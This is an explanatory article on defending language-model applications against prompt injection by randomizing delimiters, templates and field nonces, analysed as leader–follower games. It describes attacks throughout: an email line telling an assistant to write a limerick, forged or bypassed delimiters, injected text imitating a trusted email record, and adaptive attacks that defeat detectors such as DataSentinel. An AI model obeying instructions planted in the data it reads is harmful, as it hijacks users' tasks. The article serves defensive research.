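# Randomized and moving target defenses against adaptive prompt injection attackers

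## Prompt injection, delimiters and attackers who adapt

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants text in the material the model processes, and the model acts on it instead of on the user's request. Software developer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. In August 2026 OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still fairly few.

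Some defenses randomly change the prompt on every request, so that attackers cannot know what prompt their text will be inserted into. Whether this helps depends on how applications build prompts and what attackers can find out.

### One string of text

An application usually combines a user's request with the developer's instructions and any other material the task needs before sending it to the model. Its code inserts these pieces into a template, which is fixed wording with gaps for them. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of one common template language, describes the result as "one flat token stream". Tokens are the short chunks of text, each stored as a number, that a model works on. The model has to infer from the stream itself which parts carry authority.

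Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put this into notation, with *s* for the instruction, *x* for the data and *f* for the model. The application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ joins two strings end to end without recording where the first one stops. An attacker who controls some of the data replaces *x* with *x̃*, a version that contains the attacker's own instruction. The injection succeeds if *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

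Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email from a bicycle shop about a repair. At the bottom, the shop's owner has added a line asking any AI that processes the message to write a limerick about bicycles instead of a summary. If the user gets a limerick, the injection worked. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't use the assistant but plants text in something it reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a software tool. The email is untrusted text, meaning the part of the input that an attacker may have written. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its developer's rules. The limerick is harmless, but an injection can do damage when the assistant can send mail or run commands.

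Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix does not carry over to language models, because a database engine processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data in a way that ordinary language does not. *On the Inseparability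 of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and lack an enforced separation between them. The proof leaves open how rare or difficult successful attacks can become, which is all that a randomized defense could change.

Model developers wrap text in role tags that mark it as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much models rely on these tags. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they tagged an entire conversation as user input, including passages of the model's own reasoning. In the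 open model gpt-oss-20b, the probes still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, because the style of the writing outweighed the tag. Randomizing a label makes it harder for an attacker to predict, but that gives little protection if the model gives the label little weight.

### Delimiters and Willison's objection

A delimiter is a string that marks where untrusted text begins and ends. Liu and colleagues found developers using triple quotation marks, XML tags and random character sequences. The template includes a statement that the text between the delimiters is data to process and contains no instructions. In the bicycle example, the email, including its request for a limerick, would sit between two delimiters.

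A 2023 course from DeepLearning.AI and OpenAI recommended using delimiters to avoid prompt injection. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, replied with two demonstrations. In the first, the attacker's text contained the delimiter itself, so the rest of the text seemed to lie outside the marked region. Willison granted that an application can easily prevent this by stripping the delimiter from incoming text or generating a random one each time. In the second, the attacker's text contained no delimiter. It made it look as if the model had already delivered the requested summary, then added a new request, and the model complied. Willison argued that delimiters fail because marked and unmarked text both end up in one sequence of integers, and an attacker has practically unlimited sequences to try.

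Of the two demonstrated attacks, a random delimiter stops only the one that copies the delimiter, because an attacker cannot forge a closing mark they cannot guess. It does nothing about text that leaves the delimiter alone. The benefit of randomizing therefore depends on how many workable attacks need the delimiter, and we cannot tell that from a couple of examples on a 2023 model. Official advice is similarly guarded. David C lists marking data among the techniques that can make injection harder, but warns against any product whose makers claim it can "stop" the attack.

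Models have also become much harder to inject since 2023. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed about 6,000 injection attempts to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and never extracted its secret. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, all 720 attempts failed against three newer Claude models in the company's coding tool, where a separate classifier also checks actions before they run. Willison credits the labs' training for much of the improvement. He still advises against deployments in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed even after thousands of attempts have failed.

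### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Researchers define a successful attack differently. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) counts a success when the model doesn't refuse and its answer addresses the planted instruction. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that browse the web for a user, and scores each run on whether the system lands on the attacker's page, whether it interacts with that page, and whether it completes the harmful action. The same run can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Rates from different papers are therefore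 only loosely comparable, and the safest comparisons are between two conditions in the same experiment.

The choice of attacks matters even more. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes such a benchmark as one that "fixes the attack strings before the defense is deployed". Static tests are popular because they need few resources and are easy to repeat. An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and revises the attack after seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker, for example, knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its model's weights, and gets up to ten rounds of feedback. Their non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defense and uses one fixed page.

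Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a defense that marks text with delimiters and found that the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore weak evidence that a randomized defense works, and weaker still if none of those attacks tried to imitate a delimiter.

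A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much either. The paper on *RAISED* (2026), a training method meant to make models resist injection, reports a test with a program that searches for injections by trial and reward. For most configurations the reward never rose above zero, so the search had no signal for ranking candidates. The paper rightly concludes that a failed run of this sort "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

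### What the attacker knows

Saying that an attacker "knows how the defense works" is clear when the defense never changes, but it could mean three things when the defense is randomized. Suppose the email assistant picks a pair of delimiters from a list of a hundred each time it processes a message. The attacker may know the method, which is that the assistant picks delimiters at random. The attacker may also know the options, here the hundred pairs and how often each comes up. And the attacker may know the current draw, which is the pair that will surround this email.

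Security engineers accept Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a defender should assume the adversary knows the whole design and rest security on a small secret such as a key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning and name two properties a legitimate secret should have. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an adversary who queries the system must not be able to extract it. They write that randomness chosen afresh for each input qualifies as long as its distribution is public, but a fixed random value added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) likewise lists a defense's random values separately from their distribution among the things a defender might reveal or withhold.

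By the same test, it is better to generate a new random delimiter for every request. If the assistant keeps one delimiter for a year, a single reply that happens to repeat it lets an attacker use it for the rest of that year. If the delimiter is used for only one email, it has already expired by the time anyone sees it.

The assumption that attackers know the method is realistic too. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to recover the format in which an agent (a program that lets a model call tools and act on the results) presents data to its model. An attacker can inspect open source code, run the product locally, intercept its traffic, or get the model to disclose the format. Any of these could reveal the method, and probably the set of options, but none reveals which option the application will randomly draw when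 it later processes another person's email.

Papers differ in what they mean by "white-box". Wang and colleagues, whose defense picks delimiters from a list, use it for an attacker who has the method and the full list, and "black-box" for one without the list. Neither attacker knows which delimiter is currently in use. Nasr and colleagues use "white-box" in the more usual sense, for a far stronger attacker with complete access to the model's internals.

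### Three places to put the randomness

Wang and colleagues randomize the delimiters and the template around the untrusted text. The email itself is unchanged, but its author can no longer tell which delimiters enclose it or how the surrounding instructions are worded.

Other defenses change the names and identifiers inside structured data. When an agent fetches an email, the model usually receives a record with labeled fields such as sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, while the attacker writes the subject and body. Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker can write a body that imitates the record's structure, so that the model treats part of it as a second email from someone the user trusts. The model then continues the user's task with false data, so the attack needs no injected instruction. The randomized defense attaches a nonce, a random string generated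 for one use, to each field name, and the prompt tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. Choi and colleagues also usefully scored attacks separately by whether the attacker made no guess at the nonce, guessed wrong or guessed right, which comes close to measuring how much keeping the nonce secret helps.

The remaining option is to alter the untrusted text itself. Liu and colleagues describe paraphrasing, in which a model rewords the data before the main task begins, and retokenization, which breaks rarer words into smaller tokens. The attacker has no hidden string to match, but needs an attack that still works if its wording changes. A faithful paraphrase of the bicycle shop's email would presumably still mention the limerick, but some attacks depend heavily on wording. When Ye and colleagues reworded injected text that imitated a model's private reasoning, keeping the argument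 but removing the characteristic style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Nobody had designed those attacks to survive rewording, however, so the result covers only static attacks.

Each of these defenses needs to make a successful attack much harder for someone who knows the method, and probably the set of options, but not the current draw. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* dismisses the difference between an attack that takes one second and one that takes ten, and Nasr and colleagues give no credit to a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. Their standard suits an attacker who can rehearse in private, where a failure wastes only computing time. If the attacker must practice on the live system, each failed attempt also leaves traces, and David C suggests that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of someone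 refining an attack. Needing ten times as many attempts could therefore be ruinous for an attacker who has to email each one to the victim, even if it would be trivial for one who rehearses on a private copy.

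## Committing first: when a random choice helps the defender

Developers decide how an application builds its prompts before any attacker writes to it, and an attacker can study the application before deciding what to write. Game theorists model this as a leader–follower (or Stackelberg) game, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower observes it and responds. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, note that cybersecurity models often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that attackers will observe defenses and react to them.

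### The game

The defender has a set of options, such as different prompt formats, and the attacker has a set of attacks. If the defender uses option *d* and the attacker uses attack *a*, the defender receives the payoff *U*<sub>D</sub>(*d*, *a*) and the attacker receives *U*<sub>A</sub>(*d*, *a*). A defender who always uses the same option plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy σ gives each option *d* a probability σ(*d*), and the option that comes up on one occasion is the draw. The defender's expected payoff from a mixed strategy is the average over possible draws:

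$$U_D(\sigma, a) = \sum_{d} \sigma(d)\, U_D(d, a)$$

The attacker's expected payoff has the same form, and a best response to σ is an attack that maximizes it. The attacker doesn't need to randomize, because a mixture of attacks can't do better on average than the best attack in it.

The usual solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender chooses the mixed strategy with the highest payoff for the defender, given that the attacker will choose a best response to it. If several attacks tie as best responses, the attacker picks the one the defender likes most:

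$$\sigma^* \in \arg\max_{\sigma}\ \max_{a \in BR(\sigma)} U_D(\sigma, a)$$

Here *BR*(σ) is the set of best responses. When several attacks are equally good for the attacker, we assume the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender can generally adjust the probabilities slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers that attack, and that the assumption only makes the optimum well defined. If the attacker instead breaks ties against the defender, the defender may have no best strategy. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* where the defender's payoff can get as close as you like to a limit without reaching it.

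In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The tie-breaking rule therefore makes no difference, because two attacks that are equally good for the attacker do the defender the same harm.

### Two formats and three attacks

Suppose an email assistant can present messages to its model in format A or format B, and there are two known attacks. Attack 1 succeeds 90% of the time against format A and 10% of the time against format B. Attack 2 does the reverse. The attacker wants the highest possible success rate and the defender wants the lowest, so the game is zero-sum.

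If the assistant always uses format A, the attacker uses attack 1 and succeeds 90% of the time. If it always uses format B, the attacker switches to attack 2 and has the same success rate. If the assistant instead flips a fair coin for each email, attack 1 succeeds 90% of the time against format A and 10% of the time against format B, so its overall success rate is (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%. Attack 2 does no better. The coin flip helps because the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing which format the assistant will use, even though neither format has become stronger.

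An even split is the best the defender can do here. If the assistant uses format A with probability *p*, attack 1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8*p* and attack 2 with probability 0.9 − 0.8*p*. Moving *p* away from one half makes one of them more successful. With longer lists of formats and attacks, the defender can find the best mixture by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. The program finds the mixture with the smallest *v* such that no attack's average success rate exceeds *v*. Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that such programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the lists.

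Now add attack 3, which succeeds 60% of the time against both formats.

| Defender's strategy | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always format A | 90% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Always format B | 10% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The mixture still beats either fixed format, but it now loses 60% of the time. No other mixture of the two formats can do better, because attack 3 works equally well against both. The exact split also matters less than before, since any probability of format A between 37.5% and 62.5% gives the same 60%.

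More generally, write *L*(*d*, *a*) for the success rate of attack *a* against option *d*. The loss from the best mixture always lies between two numbers:

$$\max_a \min_d L(d,a)\ \le\ \min_\sigma \max_a \sum_d \sigma(d) L(d,a)\ \le\ \min_d \max_a L(d,a)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from the best fixed option, which is 90% in the example. The left-hand side is the highest success rate that any single attack is guaranteed, whichever option the defender draws. It was 10% with two attacks and is 60% with three. If the two sides are equal, randomization can't help.

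Randomization helps only if different attacks beat different options and the attacker must choose an attack without seeing which option was drawn.

When the same attack is the best one against every option, mixing in a weaker option makes the defense worse. Suppose that one attack succeeds 20% of the time against format C and 40% of the time against format D, and that no other attack does better against either. Against an even mixture, it succeeds 30% of the time. Any mixture averages the two rates, so the result can't be lower than 20%, and the defender should always use format C. A weaker option can still be worth including if it is vulnerable to different attacks. In the original two-attack game, suppose attack 2 succeeded 95% of the time against format B instead of 90%. Format B would then be the worse of the two fixed formats, but the best mixture would use it nearly half the time, and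 the attacker would succeed only about 51% of the time.

### What commitment is worth

In the format example, randomization does all the work. Committing first can be valuable in its own right when the game isn't zero-sum. Conitzer illustrates this with a small game, in which each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

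If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader does even better by committing to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right is still slightly better for the follower, and the leader gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the mixture approaches an even split, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5.

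In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as the same player's Nash equilibrium payoffs. For the strong Stackelberg case, Korzhyk and colleagues explain that the leader can always commit to the Nash strategy. The follower then plays a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favor, so the leader gets at least the Nash equilibrium payoff.

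In a zero-sum game, commitment brings no extra gain. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the most the leader can guarantee equals the least the follower can hold the leader to. The optimal strategy is therefore the same whether the players move at the same time or the leader moves first, and the defender loses nothing by announcing the probabilities. In the two-attack example, the developer could publish that the assistant flips a fair coin, and the best attack would still succeed 50% of the time. This agrees with Kerckhoffs' principle, since only the result of the flip has to stay secret.

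Korzhyk and colleagues studied what defenders should do when they can't tell whether attackers are watching. They used security games, in which a defender spreads limited guards over a set of targets and an attacker picks one. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. They also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack at a time and guards tied to fixed groups of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. It failed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once. These figures come from games about guarding places and don't carry over to prompt formats, but the zero-sum result still applies because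 it holds for any finite list of options and attacks.

### What the attacker observes

The leader–follower game assumes that the attacker observes the distribution, meaning the probability of each option. If the attacker also saw which option was drawn, then in the format example it would use attack 1 against format A and attack 2 against format B, and would succeed 90% of the time, as if the defender had never randomized.

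The argument works for any game. Let *V*(*d*) be the defender's payoff when the attacker knows that the option is *d* and responds to it. If the attacker always sees the draw, the defender's expected payoff is

$$\sum_d \sigma(d)\, V(d)\ \le\ \max_d V(d)$$

If the attacker sees the defender's draw before acting, the defender's expected payoff from randomizing is an average of the options' payoffs. That average can't exceed the best option's payoff, so the defender might as well use that option. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a distribution from randomizing over which option to commit to. In Conitzer's game, a leader whose draw is visible can't get more than 2, whatever the probabilities. Lin and colleagues make the same argument about hidden sensors in a network.

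Whether the draw stays hidden depends on timing. An, Kempe and colleagues assume in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* that an attack on an airport takes too much preparation for anyone to see where today's checkpoints are and strike immediately. The protection is stronger in indirect prompt injection, because the bicycle shop's owner writes the email before the assistant draws a format for it, so there is no draw to see. But in a chat, if the application keeps one format for the whole conversation, a malicious user may learn it from an early reply and tailor the next message to it.

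In some models of moving target defense, which keeps changing the properties of a system that attacks depend on, the attacker has an intermediate amount of information. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020), the attacker knows the defender's strategy and the system's previous configuration but not its current one. An attack takes time, and the attacker benefits only during the period between its completion and the next switch. Knowing the previous configuration helps the attacker because the probabilities for the next one depend on it. The defender has a reason to make them depend on it, since some switches use more resources than others. If an application draws each prompt format independently, knowing the last format doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

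Attackers may also not know the defender's full distribution. An and colleagues model an attacker who starts with a prior belief about the defender's probabilities, watches a limited number of draws and updates the belief after each one. In their airport example, the attacker might watch for 20 days and strike a week later. Watching takes resources and risks detection, so the attacker has to decide when to stop.

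*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) shows that in zero-sum security games, a defender facing such an attacker often doesn't need a different strategy. A strategy designed for a fully informed attacker limits what every attack can achieve, whatever the attacker believes. In the two-attack example, the coin holds both attacks to 50% whether the attacker has seen a thousand prompts or none.

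What the defender may miss is a chance to exploit the attacker's ignorance. Blum and colleagues bound this missed gain, using payoffs between −1 and 1. If the defender has *m* guards who can each cover at most *d* targets, and the attacker has seen *k* draws, the missed gain is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mdk)}{k}}$$

The bound shrinks fairly slowly. With one guard who covers one target, the explicit version in their proof is about 0.45 after 100 observations and about 0.06 after 10,000. They also construct games in which the missed gain stays close to 0.5, because the guards can cover far more targets than the number of draws the attacker has seen. "Almost optimal" therefore describes attackers who have watched for a long time. But the missed gain is only a bonus, and a defender who doesn't know how much attackers have seen would be unwise to rely on it.

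Limited observation can hurt the leader when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose the leader in Conitzer's game commits to Up with probability 0.499 and Down with probability 0.501, and the follower sees five draws and treats their frequencies as the true probabilities. Nearly half the time, most of those draws will be Up, and the follower will play Left. The leader then gets about 0.5 instead of 2.5. The leader's average is about 1.5, which is worse than the 2 it could get by always playing Down. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) analyzes this problem and concludes that the ideal commitment can be "far from ideal in finite-observation settings". Blum and colleagues also give a non-zero-sum game in which planning for a fully informed attacker lowers the defender's payoff by close to 0.5, even when the attacker has seen many draws.

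### How well the assumptions fit prompt injection

Researchers disagree about how often real security problems are zero-sum. Blum and colleagues call the assumption mild and name two deployed patrol systems that use it. Korzhyk and colleagues write that security games in deployed applications are not zero-sum, since an attacker may also care about factors such as the cost of an attack or its propaganda value. Prompt injection isn't strictly zero-sum either, because developers also care how well the assistant does its ordinary work under each format, and attackers also care about effort and the risk of getting caught. Treating the attack success rate as the only payoff is still a sensible, cautious choice when the aim is to limit successful attacks, because a mixture that holds every listed attack to 50% success does so whatever the attacker wants.

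**Known payoffs.** In a general leader–follower game, the defender has to know what the attacker wants in order to predict the response. If there are several possible types of attacker, finding the best commitment is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case efficiently), according to a 2006 proof by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that Korzhyk and colleagues cite. The zero-sum version needs only a table of success rates, which developers have to estimate from tests. If every estimate is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the mixture calculated from the table loses at most 10 points more than the best possible mixture against the same attacks. However, a new version of the model can change every rate at once, and developers then have to measure them again.

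Defenders could also learn from attackers' behavior. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia) presents an algorithm that starts with no information about the attacker's payoffs and improves the defender's strategy by observing responses to different random deployments. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2018) takes a related approach for defenders who lack information about potential attackers. This kind of learning requires the defender to see what the attacker did, but a successful prompt injection, unlike an attack on an airport, may go unnoticed.

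Assuming a **rational attacker** is harmless in the zero-sum game, because an attacker who fails to find the best response does no better than one who finds it. It matters more that the game scores a single attempt, since someone trying to steal a password may need only one success across several. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, with a new random draw each time, an attacker who can send five emails succeeds at least once about 97% of the time.

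**A credible commitment.** In Conitzer's game, the leader's promise to play Down isn't credible on its own, because Up always gives the leader a higher payoff once the follower has chosen. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies leaders who can break a promise undetected because some of their actions look the same to the follower. Prompt defenses largely avoid the problem. The application's code makes the random draw, so nobody has to resist changing the choice at the last moment, and the limit on the attacker's success holds whether or not the attacker believes the announced probabilities. But if the code uses a predictable random number generator, or the server reuses one draw for thousands of requests, the attacker is playing a different game from the one the developer solved.

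**A complete list of attacks.** This assumption fits prompt injection worst. Guards at an airport protect a known set of terminals, but nobody can list every text an attacker might write. Adding an attack to the list can raise the defender's calculated loss but never lower it, so an incomplete list gives a lower bound on the true loss. In the example, a developer who knew only attacks 1 and 2 would report a loss of 50% when the true figure was 60%. The gap can be far larger in practice, as Nasr and colleagues found when they let attackers adapt to a delimiter defense. Willison's second demonstration, which left the delimiter alone, works like attack 3 against a defense that randomizes only its delimiters.

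Testing each format separately may miss such an attack. Attack 3 is the best response to the even mixture but not to format A or format B alone, so a tester looking for the strongest attack on each format would find only attacks 1 and 2. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem for intruders choosing a route through a network of hidden sensors. The best route against a mixture of sensor layouts may not be the best route against any one of them, and finding it exactly is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore searches heuristically, and they warn that failing to find a better route doesn't prove that none exists. A search for injections has the same limitation and must cover a much larger space.

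The game also assumes that the attacker picks one attack at a time, but an email has room for more than one injection. Korzhyk and colleagues found that several of their results fail when an attacker can hit more than one target. Suppose attacks 1 and 2 could share an email without interfering with each other, and their chances of success were independent once the format was fixed. At least one would then succeed 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% of the time with either format, so the coin flip would not help the defender. Real injections may well interfere with each other, which makes 91% an upper-end figure for this example, but a fair test of a randomized defense has to let the attacker try combinations.

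## Published game models of defense selection

Researchers have built leader–follower games to choose defenses for spam filters, web servers and, more recently, language models. The games differ most in whether the defender randomizes and in where the payoffs come from.

### Randomized classifiers and web servers

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as harmless and malicious. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, asked how a defender with two classifiers should choose between them. In their model, the defender picks the probability *p* of using classifier 1 on each input. The attacker has seen a long record of past decisions but doesn't know which classifier will check the next input. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can efficiently reconstruct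 it from its decisions, so a defender would be unwise to rely on keeping a single classifier secret.

In what they call a targeted attack, the attacker designs one input to fool one of the classifiers. The input always fools that classifier, and it fools the other with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. The attack's success rate is therefore

$$1-(1-p)\Delta \ \text{ against classifier 1}, \qquad 1-p\Delta \ \text{ against classifier 2}$$

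The attacker picks the larger of the two, so the defender's best choice is an equal split, which limits the attack's success rate to 1 − Δ/2. An equal split remains best even when one classifier is much more accurate than the other. The benefit can be tiny, though. If each classifier makes mistakes on 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, and the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Two prompt templates that differ only slightly in wording could have the same problem, because an injection that works against one would probably work against the other.

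The defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad class of inputs. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an attacker who found an input that fools both classifiers would always succeed, whatever the probability of using each one. They calculate payoffs from formulas, not from observed attacks. Their experiment, on Enron emails, tested only how well an attacker could reconstruct the filters. Randomizing between two filters made this harder, but the advantage shrank as the filters were trained on more data and became more alike.

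A defender can also randomize the settings of a single classifier. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý et al. (2014) randomized a detector's balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Using sample performance curves from a network intrusion detector, they found that this pushes a rational attacker toward less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the defender's expected loss.

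In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) based their payoffs on records of real software flaws. They built a web application that could run in PHP or Python and use a MySQL or PostgreSQL database, which gave four configurations. The defender moves first, committing to a probability for each configuration. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the current configuration, and picks one attack. There are three types of attacker, each with its own list of between 34 and 269 attacks. The defender knows how likely each type is but not which one it faces.

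The payoffs come from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog in which experts score the severity of known flaws. If the attack works against the current configuration, the defender loses the flaw's impact score, and the attacker gains a score that also reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit. Otherwise both get zero. Choosing among all four configurations with equal probability gave the defender an average payoff of −5. The best mixture used only the two PostgreSQL configurations, each half the time, and gave −3.25. More variety would have made the application less secure because the MySQL configurations were open to more damaging attacks.

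Switching also has a cost, since moving to a different database means copying the data. If *K*<sub>ij</sub> is the cost of moving from configuration *i* to configuration *j*, and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of configuration *i*, the defender maximizes

$$\text{security payoff} - \alpha \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j$$

The weight α expresses how much the defender cares about switching costs. The engineers set these costs by hand, at 2 for a change of language, 5 or 6 for a change of database and 9 or 10 for both. The best mixture then stayed the same for every α from 0 to 1, because the two safest configurations had a low switching cost between them. Sengupta and colleagues then raised that cost from 2 to 10. From α = 0.4, their program gave all four configurations equal probability. Near α = 2, it used only the two MySQL configurations, which were less secure but had a low switching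 cost between them.

In Li and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the previous configuration, and the defender's probabilities for choosing the next one depend on it too. The defender also decides how long to wait before the next switch, and aims to minimize the long-run average of attack losses and switching costs. Li and colleagues proved that an optimal strategy exists and that their algorithm can approximate it as closely as the defender wants. In simulations with the same four configurations and vulnerability scores, this strategy had a lower cost for the defender than Sengupta and colleagues' mixture. When switching costs mattered enough, it moved the application to one configuration and left it there.

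Switching costs should matter much less for prompt formats, because the application only has to insert different strings. A format that makes the assistant worse at summarizing email hurts the defender every time the assistant uses it, not just after a switch, so that loss belongs in the ordinary payoffs. The other payoffs are harder to set, because there is no equivalent of the vulnerability database to take them from. In Sengupta and colleagues' game, a flaw either affects a configuration or doesn't, while the same injection may work on some attempts and fail on others.

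### Games against jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model jailbreaking as a game over many rounds of a chat. In each round, the defender leads by answering, refusing or redirecting the conversation, and the attacker reads the reply before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and every other outcome scores 0 for both. The defender benefits from looking several rounds ahead because a polite redirection may avoid a jailbreak now but give the attacker material for a better prompt later.

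Working backward from the last round would solve the game in principle, but the defender would have to list every possible prompt, which nobody can do. Han and Zhu instead adapted a search method from robot motion planning that explores a space by growing a tree of small steps. Their defense runs this search to simulate what an attacker might try next, stores the prompts that led to jailbreaks, and blocks new prompts that closely resemble them.

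Han and Zhu tested the defense with real prompts on four models that newer ones have since overtaken. With a budget of 100 prompts per run, the stronger of two simulated attackers averaged 46.4 jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V3 without the defense and 17.7 with it. On Llama-3.1-70B, the average fell only from 33.8 to 27.2. Han and Zhu argue that the defense is precise because it blocked few prompts, but they don't report how often it would block ordinary requests. The results reflect the search-and-block rule more than the game, since the defense doesn't compute the game's full equilibrium.

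The defender in this game has no reason to randomize, because the attacker sees each reply before responding and does not have to guess it.

*DataSentinel* (2025) applies game theory directly to prompt injection. It builds on an older method, known-answer detection, in which the application asks a separate detector model to repeat a secret key and then adds the untrusted text. If the text is harmless, the detector should repeat the key. If the text contains an injected instruction, such as one to write a limerick, the detector should follow that instead, and the missing key reveals the injection. The method therefore needs a detector that injections can easily hijack.

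The leader chooses the detector's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the attacker chooses the injected text:

$$\min_{\text{detector}}\ \max_{\text{injection}}\ \text{detection loss}$$

Training alternates between searching for injections that the current detector misses and adjusting the detector to catch them. The formula resembles the one for the best mixture in a zero-sum game, but it minimizes over single detectors rather than probability distributions over them, so training produces the best fixed detector it can find. The key is secret, but the game doesn't optimize how the defender picks it.

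In the original tests, which covered nine existing attacks and six models, DataSentinel flagged almost no harmless inputs and missed at most 7% of injections. It also did well against three adaptive attacks, as long as the injected task differed from the user's task.

Later tests were much less favorable. Nasr and colleagues bypassed the detector in every case on two tasks from the original evaluation, sentiment analysis and spam detection. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a white-box adaptive attack that succeeded 100% of the time on tasks it had not been tuned on. Keeping the key secret gave no protection against this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know the key if the detector repeats it anyway.

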